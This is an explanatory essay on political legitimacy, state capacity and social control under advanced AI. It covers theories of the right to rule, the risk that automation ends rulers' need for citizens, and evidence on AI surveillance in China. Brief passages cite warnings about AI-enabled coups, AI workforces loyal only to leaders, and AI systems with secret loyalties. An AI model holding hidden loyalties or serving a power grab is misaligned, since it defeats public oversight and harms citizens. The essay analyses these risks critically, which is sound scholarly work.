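# Political legitimacy and social control under advanced AI

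## What do legitimacy, state capacity and social control mean?

Political legitimacy can mean either a government's right to rule or people's belief that it has that right. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides, such as collecting taxes, policing streets or running schools. Social control is the means by which a society or its government gets people to conform, from custom and persuasion to monitoring and force. All three bear on rulers' long-standing dependence on the people they rule. Rulers need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and they need most people to obey most of the time even when no police are present. Anyone whose help a ruler needs can withhold it, and that possibility has limited what governments do.

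Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work of officials, analysts and police at least as well as humans can, could weaken this dependence. Whether it will is a factual question, separate from the philosophical question of whether a government with such powers would rule rightfully. In everyday speech, people blur the two by using "legitimate" to mean either that a government is popular or that it has a right to rule.

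### Having the right to rule and seeming to have it

A government has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, whether or not people believe it does, and perceived legitimacy if people believe it does. Both terms apply to a polity, which is a politically organised society with its government, its citizens and the rules that bind them. Both differ from legality, which requires only that a government took power and governs by its polity's accepted rules, and from stability, which means only that the government lasts.

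Authority is harder to separate from legitimacy. It is a right to give commands that people have a duty to obey, and most philosophers have assumed that a legitimate government has it, though some now doubt this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes views on which a state may rightly issue and enforce a law even though citizens have no duty to obey it. A government can also have authority merely in fact, when enough people treat its commands as binding.

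Nazi Germany shows that a state can be effective and seem legitimate to many of its people without having a right to rule. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 by the president's lawful appointment, and in March the German parliament voted his cabinet the power to legislate alone, though only after the arrest of Communist deputies. A few years later the regime was effective, stable and widely supported. It had a show of legality and a good deal of perceived legitimacy, but no right to rule under any of the accounts below. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, the American philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) argues that even this government was justified in punishing rapists, because anyone would be justified in restraining a rapist. A government can therefore make a defensible law without having the right to make it. Conversely, people deceived by propaganda or overwhelmed by war may refuse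 to support a state that is entitled to their support.

### What could make rule rightful

Philosophers have proposed many grounds for a right to rule, including how a government gained power, how much say people have in it, and what it achieves.

The classic modern account of political legitimacy is based on consent. John Locke, in *Second Treatise of Government*, held that people are by nature free and equal, so nobody comes under another's political power "without his own consent". A father cannot consent for his son, so each person must agree on coming of age. Since few people make an express promise, Locke argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels its roads has tacitly agreed to obey its laws while there. He conceded that tacit consent does not make anyone a member of the society. He also held that people cannot give a government arbitrary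 power over their lives, because they do not have that power themselves.

The standard reply, which David Hume gave in the eighteenth century, is that most governments began in conquest or usurpation, and that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day has no real choice about leaving. Simmons keeps Locke's standard and accepts that no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects, because binding consent must be free and informed and hardly anyone has given it. He does not conclude that all states are equally bad. A state may be justified, meaning that it does enough good to merit support, and still lack the right to command. Many readers will take his conclusion about legitimacy as a reason to reject Locke's standard.

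John Rawls based legitimacy on the agreement people could reasonably give, rather than the agreement they actually gave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his principle that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can endorse "as reasonable and rational". On this view, judges, officials and candidates who argue about those essentials should offer reasons that do not depend on one religion or moral doctrine. A law can still be legitimate even if it is unjust. Rawls counts people as reasonable if they are willing to propose and keep fair terms of cooperation, and Simmons objects that this definition builds in a commitment to political solutions. A pacifist who rejects states as such counts as unreasonable, so the state can coerce them without justifying itself to them. A broader definition would include the pacifist, but then very few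 laws could pass Rawls's test.

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz starts from a different puzzle, how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate over a person if that person would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* identifies two main situations in which this happens. The authority may know better, as a drug regulator knows more than most patients about safe doses, or it may be better placed to solve a coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on. Its directive then replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons, whereas advice would only add to it. Because the test applies person by person, a pharmacologist may owe the regulator less deference than a patient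 does.

Critics reply that a political authority needs a special bond with the people it governs, which superior judgement does not create. Raz responds by considering whether consent, or identification with one's community, could create that bond. Democracy poses a related difficulty, because if only sound decisions count, voting is only a means to them. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the service conception cannot explain why a democratic decision should bind people apart from its results.

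Thomas Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that democratic decisions get their authority from the procedure used to make them. People disagree about justice, he argues, and each has a fundamental interest in having their judgement respected. A society must therefore treat its members as equals in a way that they can see, a requirement he calls public equality. Giving everyone an equal say meets this requirement. Ten, in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, explains that citizens therefore have a duty to obey even some democratic decisions that are mistaken about justice. But if a legislature forbade one innocent citizen to vote in an election or two, its decision would have no authority, because it would publicly deny the equality on which that authority rests.

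The philosopher David Estlund objected to fairness-based arguments of this kind, arguing that flipping a coin is fair too. Christiano answers that only democracy publicly treats people as equals. This seems right as far as it goes, but it will not persuade someone who thinks good outcomes matter more than an equal say. The philosophers Richard Arneson and Steven Wall, for example, would give up some political equality if doing so produced more equality overall.

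Christopher Wellman's samaritan account begins with the duty to rescue a stranger when one can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. Wellman argues that life without a state is dangerous and that only a state can free people from the danger, so each person owes it to the others to bear the state's demands. The benefit to other people then legitimises coercion, which avoids having to tell someone that force is for their own good. Klosko (2003), in *Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, doubts that a duty of rescue reaches far enough to require support for the central functions of a state. Renzo (2008), in *Duties of Samaritanism and Political Obligation*, argues that the account misses features of the relation between state and citizens that Wellman himself values. Simmons offers another relevant argument, that a state can do its work without every resident taking part, so the need for a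 state does not show that each of them must belong.

The accounts disagree most about whether a competent, benevolent government that nobody chose is legitimate. Raz's and Wellman's could in principle count it as legitimate, while Locke's and Christiano's could not. How each account applies to power exercised through AI is a separate question, but this case will be the most pressing one there.

### Why people accept a government

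For the German sociologist Max Weber, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, a regime is legitimate when its subjects have faith in it. This account describes what people believe and leaves aside whether the regime has a right to rule. People may have faith in a regime because the order is old, because the leader inspires them, or because they trust that the rulers act under law. Weber thought people behave more regularly when they have faith in an order than when they act from self-interest or habit, which means a government with that faith needs fewer police.

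David Beetham, a British political theorist, thought Weber had left out people's standards for judging power. For Beetham, power is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", which is a stricter test than whether they believe it is legitimate. Suppose most people in a hereditary monarchy have come to think that only elections confer office. They may still obey the king and tell a pollster that he is the rightful ruler, but his claim to rule no longer meets their own standard. Beetham also looked for legality and for acts that express consent, such as voting or swearing allegiance.

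Both accounts help explain why people obey a government, but neither settles whether it has the right to rule. Simmons objects to Weber's account that if belief were enough for legitimacy, a state could make itself more legitimate by indoctrination or mind control. Beetham's account is less open to this objection because he tests power against people's standards, but a government with enough influence over schools and media can shape those standards too.

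### Two kinds of state power

A government can be free to decide as it likes and yet unable to get much done. Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, used this observation to draw the standard distinction between despotic and infrastructural power. Despotic power is the range of actions that a state's rulers can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups", which include classes, churches and firms. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout its territory. Later writers use "state capacity" to mean something close to infrastructural power.

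Mann's example is a ruler he calls the Red Queen, who can have anyone nearby executed by shouting "off with his head." The Chinese emperor had this kind of power over people within reach but little control over anyone farther away. By contrast, the leaders of a modern democracy cannot kill opponents or seize their property without it counting as a coup, but the state can tax incomes at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and enforce its will almost anywhere within a day. Combining high and low levels of the two dimensions gives four ideal types.

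| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: ancient Egypt, Rome | Authoritarian: tendency of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union |

Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no overall trend. Mann traces the growth to techniques such as literacy, coinage and faster communication. Merchants and others outside the state can use these techniques too, so a new one need not shift the balance of power between a state and its society. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* describes the same ambiguity in infrastructural power itself, which can serve despotic ends, especially in war, but also gives firms and civic groups channels for contesting what the state does.

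The two kinds of power may even interfere with each other. Mann suggests that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union lost some reach into society because of their despotism, and notes that neither mobilised its people for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. On this reading, a government that needs willing help does better when it has to bargain for it. But Mann also says that all states with great infrastructural power, including democracies, are strong against individuals and weak minorities. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson later used the term "narrow corridor" for the range in which state and society are both strong and check each other.

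### Seeing and being seen

Much social control comes from outside government, as when neighbours gossip, parents scold children or employers dismiss workers. Governments add law, policing and schooling, which all work better when officials know who people are and what they do.

James C. Scott, an American political scientist, called this legibility, meaning how far a government can count, identify and classify its society. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he described how little early rulers knew of their subjects' wealth, land or even names. Villagers understood their own complicated customary rights to fields and pasture, but a tax collector from the capital could not. States responded with permanent surnames, censuses, standard measures and maps that gave each plot one owner. Governments can use such records for vaccination as easily as for conscription. Scott worried partly about error,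 because simplified records leave out local knowledge that people's lives depend on. He blamed the worst planning disasters on legibility combined with overconfident planners, an authoritarian state and a civil society too weak to resist.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed the panopticon, a prison based on an idea of his brother Samuel's, in letters of 1787. Its cells formed a ring around a central lodge, from which an inspector could see every prisoner, but no prisoner could tell whether the inspector was looking. One inspector could thus control hundreds of people, since each had to behave as though someone were watching. In 1975 the French philosopher Michel Foucault made the design famous as a model of how modern institutions train people to police themselves. Bentham also wanted the public to be free to walk in and inspect the inspector, a safeguard that popular accounts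 of the panopticon usually omit.

A panopticon needs few inspectors because prisoners cannot tell when they are being watched, but a human inspector can look into only a few cells at a time. Legibility has had a similar limit, because people had to read the files. Advanced AI could remove both limits and take over the readers' work. How would that change the relation between governments and citizens, which has rested on each side needing the other? And how should people make decisions about government now, when they cannot know what that relation will become?

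## Could AI end governments' need for their citizens' cooperation?

Rulers can have self-interested reasons to treat people well. A king who wants a bigger army has to arm more of his subjects and may have to promise them something in return. A government that relies on income tax gains when its people are educated, healthy and in work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens largely because of needs like these, and that AI could remove those needs.

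Elections let people steer a government openly, but Kulveit and colleagues think a government's everyday reliance on its people may matter even more. They think this reliance is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of responsive government to rulers' need for labour, taxes and soldiers, and the political scientist Margaret Levi, who showed how much even tax collection depends on people paying willingly. Autocracies have had similar needs. Kulveit and colleagues credit investment in schools and the rule of law with helping to turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations.

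Rulers can mistreat people they need. Slave owners needed their slaves, and Stalin's government needed the peasants whose grain it seized. Being needed helps people only when they can withhold what the ruler wants without serious harm to themselves, for instance by striking, emigrating, hiding income or refusing to serve. The question is therefore whether AI would weaken this leverage. Earlier machines mostly made workers more productive, which gave rulers more reason to bargain with them. Advanced AI could replace workers instead, and Kulveit and colleagues examine how this would affect a government's tax revenue, security forces and legal system.

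A government could stop depending on its citizens without intending to. If it keeps people in its ministries and army, it may fall behind rivals that use AI instead. AI administrators may cost less than human ones in the long run, and they can work around the clock. If they function as intended, they also do not take bribes, build factions or object on principle.

### Revenue without taxpayers

If AI systems come to do most of the work in an economy, they will also produce most of what a government can tax. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the government would then have less reason to invest in people's skills and more reason to look after the AI industry. The title of Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) refers to this loss of incentive. In their account, states and companies care about ordinary people both because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because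 they can affect whether those in charge keep their power. AI that replaces labour would remove the financial reason directly.

A common reply is that some jobs will survive because people want a human to do them. Drago and Laine accept that most parents would prefer a human teacher. But they worry that a state with nothing to gain from educated workers would have no financial reason to pay for schools.

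It is less certain that a government could collect the new revenue. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) expects income tax receipts to fall just when displaced workers need more support. Governments would then have to tax companies and capital, but AI companies could shift their profits to tax havens or demand a say in what the government funds. Carvalho also imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow the family's food and do its housework. The family then buys and sells little, so the state has little to tax. In such cases, the state no longer relies on workers but on a few firms and owners, who are better placed to refuse to pay than most taxpayers have been.

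### Police and soldiers who do not refuse

A government that antagonises its own forces risks a coup, or an uprising that nobody is willing to stop. It also has to be careful with the population from which it recruits. The more fighters a ruler needs, the more people benefit from this caution. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 article by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm a large part of the population, and power became less centralised and wealth less unequal. Automated forces could reverse that change by reducing the number of fighters a ruler needs.

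Tokson, a US law professor, argues in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (2025) that a commander of automated police would have to win over far fewer officers to control an area. In the extreme case, one person controlling the system would need no human allies. The machines would not hesitate over an order, and none of them would later tell a journalist or a court what had happened. Today's robots, as Tokson describes them, are much more limited. In China they patrol public places, scan faces for wanted people and follow a match until the police arrive, although some can knock a suspect over or fire a net.

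His example of what automation could remove comes from South Korea. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly building. Staff and members of parliament barricaded the doorways and pushed back the soldiers, who did not fire. An opposition spokeswoman grabbed one soldier's rifle, and he pulled it free and aimed it at her, but he backed down when she asked, "Aren't you ashamed of yourself?" The Assembly voted that night to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours.

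The soldiers had obeyed the order to go to the Assembly but stopped short of the violence needed to hold it. Tokson argues that machines would do whatever their commander ordered. Human restraint is not reliable, though. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and soldiers then cleared the city by firing on the crowds.

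The fewer people an operation needs, the more likely it is that none of them will refuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that an operation needs 500 officers and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. On average five will refuse, and the chance that none does is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If automation cuts the number needed to 50 and each officer is still as likely to refuse, the chance that none does rises to about 61%. With five officers, it is about 95%.

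Real refusals are not independent, because officers in a unit share training, commanders and information, and they watch one another. A soldier who would never refuse alone may refuse after three comrades have, while another with private doubts may obey because everyone else seems willing. This makes both complete obedience and the collapse of whole units more likely than the calculation implies. A single refusal among 500 would rarely stop an operation, so the danger to a ruler is that refusal will spread.

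Copies of one AI system would be more alike than any group of soldiers. They would share the same training and often receive the same instructions, so they would tend to obey or refuse together. If all 500 copies always acted identically, the same 1% figure would mean a 1% chance that they all refuse and a 99% chance that they all obey, up from under 1%. The average number of refusals would still be five. Copies facing different situations might diverge a little, but the outcome would depend mostly on whoever decided how the system responds to such orders. Developers could build it to refuse unlawful ones. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns of the opposite choice, an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders.

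### Officials and judges

Civil servants can withhold their help less visibly than soldiers, by delaying an instruction, leaking it or asking whether it is lawful. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that they can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. Officials are becoming easier to observe, because governments now gather more data about their staff and can use AI to combine records they once kept apart. A leader can then find and punish large numbers of officials who seem disloyal. Nagawa proposes updating the laws that protect officials' independence, which predate these tools.

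An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, gives an example of the resistance that could be lost. During Donald Trump's first term, a career civil servant's disclosure drew attention to the administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, and the House of Representatives later impeached Trump.

Replacing officials with AI would go further than monitoring them. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier on Security, 2025) compares public servants to ballast because their number and continuity make a government slow to change course. A new president's orders often have no effect in practice until these employees change what they do. If AI did their work, a president could change the government's behaviour at once. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, by the political scientist Gunitsky (2026), reports that the prime minister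 of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years.

Officials may resist these systems too. Gunitsky describes Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared records across more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected nepotism or embezzlement. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. A government that still relies on human officials needs their cooperation even to monitor them. A determined central government might have protected Zero Trust better than local ones did, and a government that had already replaced many of its officials with AI would face fewer objections.

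Kulveit and colleagues think courts matter for similar reasons. People write, interpret and enforce the law, and a judge or police officer can soften a harsh rule when applying it. The law also gives citizens ways to act against the state. If AI drafted legislation and decided cases, people would have less discretion, and the law might become too complex for citizens to use or challenge. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and AI could also make the law easier to use, for example by drafting an appeal for someone who can't afford a lawyer. That would help only if the court could still rule against the government.

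### When rulers give way

People can still revolt when a ruler no longer needs their work. Carvalho, following Acemoglu and Robinson, says that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and disrupted industry.

A simple model captures this reasoning. A ruler who cares only about personal wealth and power concedes when

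p × L > C

where p is the chance that a revolt succeeds if the ruler refuses, L is what the ruler would lose in a successful revolt, and C is the cost of the concession. Take L = 100 and C = 20, again as illustrations. If p is 0.3, refusing carries an expected loss of 30, so the ruler concedes. If surveillance and automated police cut p to 0.05, the expected loss is only 5 and the concession ends, although people want it as much as before. With these numbers the ruler stops conceding once p falls to 0.2, which is C divided by L. The model leaves out the cost of strikes, which AI would also reduce by keeping production going without the strikers.

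Other changes could favour citizens. If AI made a country so rich that feeding and housing everyone cost its ruler 4 instead of 20, even a 5% chance of a successful revolt would be reason enough to pay. But growth does not reduce what a ruler gives up by sharing power, so a ruler might provide comfort and refuse votes. Drago and Laine would not rely on such an arrangement, because greed and competition between states have no natural limit, and people without power could do nothing if the ruler's plans changed. Acemoglu and Robinson use a similar problem to explain why elites extended the vote. Once a threat of revolt passes, elites can take back what they handed out. The vote was a more credible promise because it gave people a lasting say over later decisions.

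Whether p will fall is also uncertain. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, agrees that AI has become an important tool of repression but argues that it also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. If these effects outweighed its use in repression, p would rise and a ruler would have to concede more.

If p did fall, rulers would also have less use for perceived legitimacy. A government spends less on policing when its citizens have the kind of faith in it that Weber described, and automated police would make that saving smaller.

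### What oil states suggest

No government has yet relied on AI for most of its revenue. The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from a resource, usually oil, that few of its people help to produce. According to the theory of the political resource curse, these governments are less accountable to their people because they do not need to tax them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its army and bureaucracy, and it has reason to develop other industries because its oil may run out. A state funded by AI might not need people for those jobs or have that reason to develop other industries.

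Oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

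Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt push some oil-rich rulers to build welfare states, as the model above would predict. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people under advanced AI, because rulers could spot nearly every serious threat early and use autonomous drones against armed uprisings.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reviews research on this pattern across many countries and finds that a large majority of studies link oil wealth to more durable autocracy. Ross cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. He adds that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960.

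The best-known challenge is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil differ from those without it in many other ways, and bad government might cause dependence on oil by driving out other industries. Haber and Menaldo therefore used data from 1800 to 2006 to study how each country changed over time, and found no systematic tendency for resources to hold democracy back.

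Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and took the profits themselves. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it democratised at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only larger producers, the difference was fivefold.

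Andersen and Ross also object to how Haber and Menaldo read the histories of 53 resource-reliant states. Most of those states had become more democratic over time, which Haber and Menaldo took as evidence against a resource curse. But states without oil had moved much further towards democracy, so oil may still have held the others back.

Ross reviews this dispute but is also a party to it. Even so, the timing supports the theory, because oil began to protect autocrats around the time they gained control of the oil revenue. Something else about the Middle East and North Africa may explain part of the gap, since most of the oil-rich countries that stayed autocratic are there. The effect may also be modest in some places. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* concludes that Russia would be somewhat more democratic without its oil and gas, but that oil and gas explain little of the variation in its politics.

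Private companies now sell the most advanced AI, much as they controlled most oil before the change of the 1970s. The evidence from oil suggests that AI would free rulers from depending on taxpayers only once the state captured a large share of the profits. Ross finds no consensus on why oil protects autocrats. People who pay little tax may demand less of a say, or rulers may use the oil money to buy support. Drago and Laine's argument depends mainly on rulers no longer needing productive citizens, so if oil protects autocrats mostly by paying for patronage, the precedent supports their argument less than it first seems to.

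### Would voters keep control?

According to Ross, oil's most robust effect is to keep autocracies from becoming democratic. The evidence that it brings down existing democracies is weaker. This gives people in established democracies some reason to think their institutions could survive a large new source of income.

Norway is the leading example. By Drago and Laine's figures, it gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, close to the third that the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets from mining. Yet Norway is among the world's richest countries, and the Congo is among the five poorest. When Drago and Laine wrote, Norway's sovereign wealth fund held over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each resident. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden points to what Norway already had when it found oil: a democracy that had been stable since independence in 1905, a capable civil service with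 little corruption, working courts, and media that scrutinised them all. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic avoided this decline.

Norway shows that voters can keep control of wealth that they did little to produce. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. Neither case tests what would happen if governments didn't need people at all. Norway still raised about 70% of its revenue from other sources and staffed its army and civil service with Norwegians, and pensioners have allies among workers who expect to grow old.

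Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens would find the resulting laws harder to understand or criticise. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Page (2026) describes a more hopeful scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which currently takes time and expertise that most voters lack.

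Both could happen at once. Better-informed voters would be harder to mislead, but they control a government only if it accepts election results. Defeated presidents leave office partly because officials and soldiers would refuse to serve one who stayed. Automation could remove that safeguard while leaving elections unchanged, so a democracy could no longer assume that defeated leaders would leave because they had in the past. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the intelligence curse, and they want democracies to strengthen their institutions before AI replaces most labour.

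### New people to depend on

A ruler who automates the state may come to depend on different people. Gunitsky, summarising an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, writes that dictators often appoint loyal mediocrities, and govern badly as a result, because capable subordinates are the ones best able to turn on them. AI seems to offer competence without the risk of betrayal, but engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge their work.

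Gunitsky calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Roman emperors and eventually auctioned off the empire. The engineers could choose which threats the ruler hears about, or delay a warning while a rival marches on the capital. Davidson and colleagues identify a related danger for whoever relies on these systems: AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.

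Russia has already made concessions to people with such skills. When IT workers began to leave after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their firms from taxes. When it ordered mobilisation seven months later, it gave IT workers waivers. An AI system may need only a few engineers to run it, but Gunitsky argues that a regime cannot know in advance which ones, so it has to keep them all.

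Most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the giant data centre central to the UAE's plans, which leaves the country exposed to US government decisions. In June 2026 a US export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

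Rulers could escape some of this dependence. Carvalho considers a future in which advanced AI is cheap to develop and run anywhere, which he thought had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A government with its own copy of a capable model could keep using it even if a supplier or foreign power wanted it to stop. The government would also need fewer engineers if AI systems could maintain themselves. Gunitsky does not expect this in the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who does.

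Even if rulers still need engineers and suppliers, other citizens may gain little from it. Russia's exemptions went to IT workers and their firms, while other men could still be sent to the front. Buying off a few thousand specialists costs a ruler far less than buying off a whole population, and the specialists have no particular reason to bargain for anyone else's schools or votes. By contrast, taxpayers and conscripts were so numerous that rulers often had to offer them things that benefited most of the country.

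## How much control does AI surveillance give a government?

Rulers who do not fear revolt have less reason to make concessions, and surveillance is the most direct way AI could reduce that fear. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) reports that 11 African governments have spent a total of more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria. This spending does not show that the systems work, because officials may buy one when its seller exaggerates what it can do or when other governments have one. There is less evidence about what surveillance achieves than about what governments spend on it, and most of the statistical work concerns China.

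### What surveillance has done in China

Police tend to buy surveillance equipment where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look useless, because the places with the most of it would also have many protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used the weather to avoid this problem. Some weather makes unrest more likely, especially when people elsewhere in the country are already protesting. They tested whether such weather led to less unrest in prefectures (the level of government below the province) where police had already bought more facial recognition than elsewhere. They used 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, and local police contracts for facial recognition from 2013 to 2019.

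An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's stock of police AI cut the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. The estimate is imprecise. In the simplest analysis it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the usual 5% level once the analysis accounts for population. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by half or more. Cameras without facial recognition made no detectable difference. Neither did facial recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and banks, which makes it less likely that calmer prefectures simply had more modern governments.

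Although the weather was outside police control, police forces chose what to buy, so those with more AI may have differed in other ways, such as having better informers. The unrest data come from news reports, which Chinese censors can suppress, though the results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of events. The contracts also don't show how officers used the software. Beraja and colleagues do not credit AI with most of China's political stability, but their results suggest that AI much less capable than today's made some protests less likely.

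They also found that police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs. This is a small, early example of automation reducing the number of people a government needs for policing.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, reaches a similar result with finer data. It uses computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and links their locations to 136,330 protests in China. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Camera density alone had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests. Protests were rarer within about 200 metres of the most closely watched places, though some may have moved a few streets away. These associations could partly reflect where police chose to buy the technology. Still, both studies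 suggest that footage reduces protest across a city mainly when software can identify the people filmed.

*To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu 2020) examines what a government does once it can identify its opponents. In Xu's theory, a dictator who cannot tell committed opponents from people with mild grievances has to spend money on services for everyone, to keep the mildly discontented from joining a protest that committed opponents might start. Better information makes it cheaper to arrest the committed opponents, so the theory predicts that surveillance will increase political arrests and slow the growth of public services.

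To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance programme. Its first phase, which ended in 2005, linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and added software that searched websites for keywords. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip. About 40 prefectures finished this phase early. Xu compared their counties with others between 1994 and 2007, and found that completing the system raised spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6% to 11.6%, depending on the method.

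The second phase installed street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts, in three waves completed between 2008 and 2012. Using records of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017, Xu estimated that the cameras added roughly 0.1 detentions per county per year. The average was 0.13, so political arrests almost doubled. The increase is about one extra known detention per county every ten years, though arresting one organiser may prevent several protests.

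Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system, as the theory predicts. The shortfall was larger than the extra spending on security, so the cost of policing cannot fully explain it. Education spending did not clearly change, which fits the theory less well. Xu's detention records miss cases that never became public, and the security budgets also cover ordinary policing. By 2017, pilot counties and other counties had similar numbers of political prisoners. Perhaps the police had already arrested most of the people they wanted, or opponents had become harder to find.

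Xu's study mostly concerns databases and ordinary cameras, because facial recognition arrived only towards the end of the period it covers. Even so, it comes closest to directly testing the worry that rulers will do less for people whose opposition they can control. The surveillance seems to have weakened one of local governments' reasons for expanding services, but it did not make them stop providing services.

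The China Dissent Monitor has recorded rising dissent even as digital controls have tightened, as Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. This is compatible with the other findings, since dissent might have risen faster without surveillance. People still have grievances over unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water. The Chinese state still relies on neighbourhood committees and local officials to watch people in person. Countries without such networks can now buy parts of China's system ready-made. Carrozza and colleagues suspect that AI will make more difference in those countries, but they give no measurements for them.

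Counts of arrests can mislead too, because governments hide some repression and because police need not arrest people who are too frightened to act. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, model a government that can conceal what it does to activists. If concealment becomes easier, the government has more reason to repress and hides more of its repression, so visible repression can fall while total repression rises. They combined public records with opinion surveys to estimate visible and total repression in Russia from 2020 to 2025. Visible repression rose over those years, but their estimate of total repression was near its maximum throughout. This result depends on their model and on how honestly Russians answered the surveys.

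The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere" (2024) quotes an MIT economist who says autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because technology will let them stop unrest before it starts. If so, a fall in arrests would be weak evidence that a government had become more tolerant.

### Ten threats among a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI is good at recognising people the police already want, but doubt that it can pick out unknown future opponents from a whole population. A system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police act. With a lower threshold, the police miss fewer opponents but harass more harmless people, who may then turn against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, and argue that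 better AI will not remove it.

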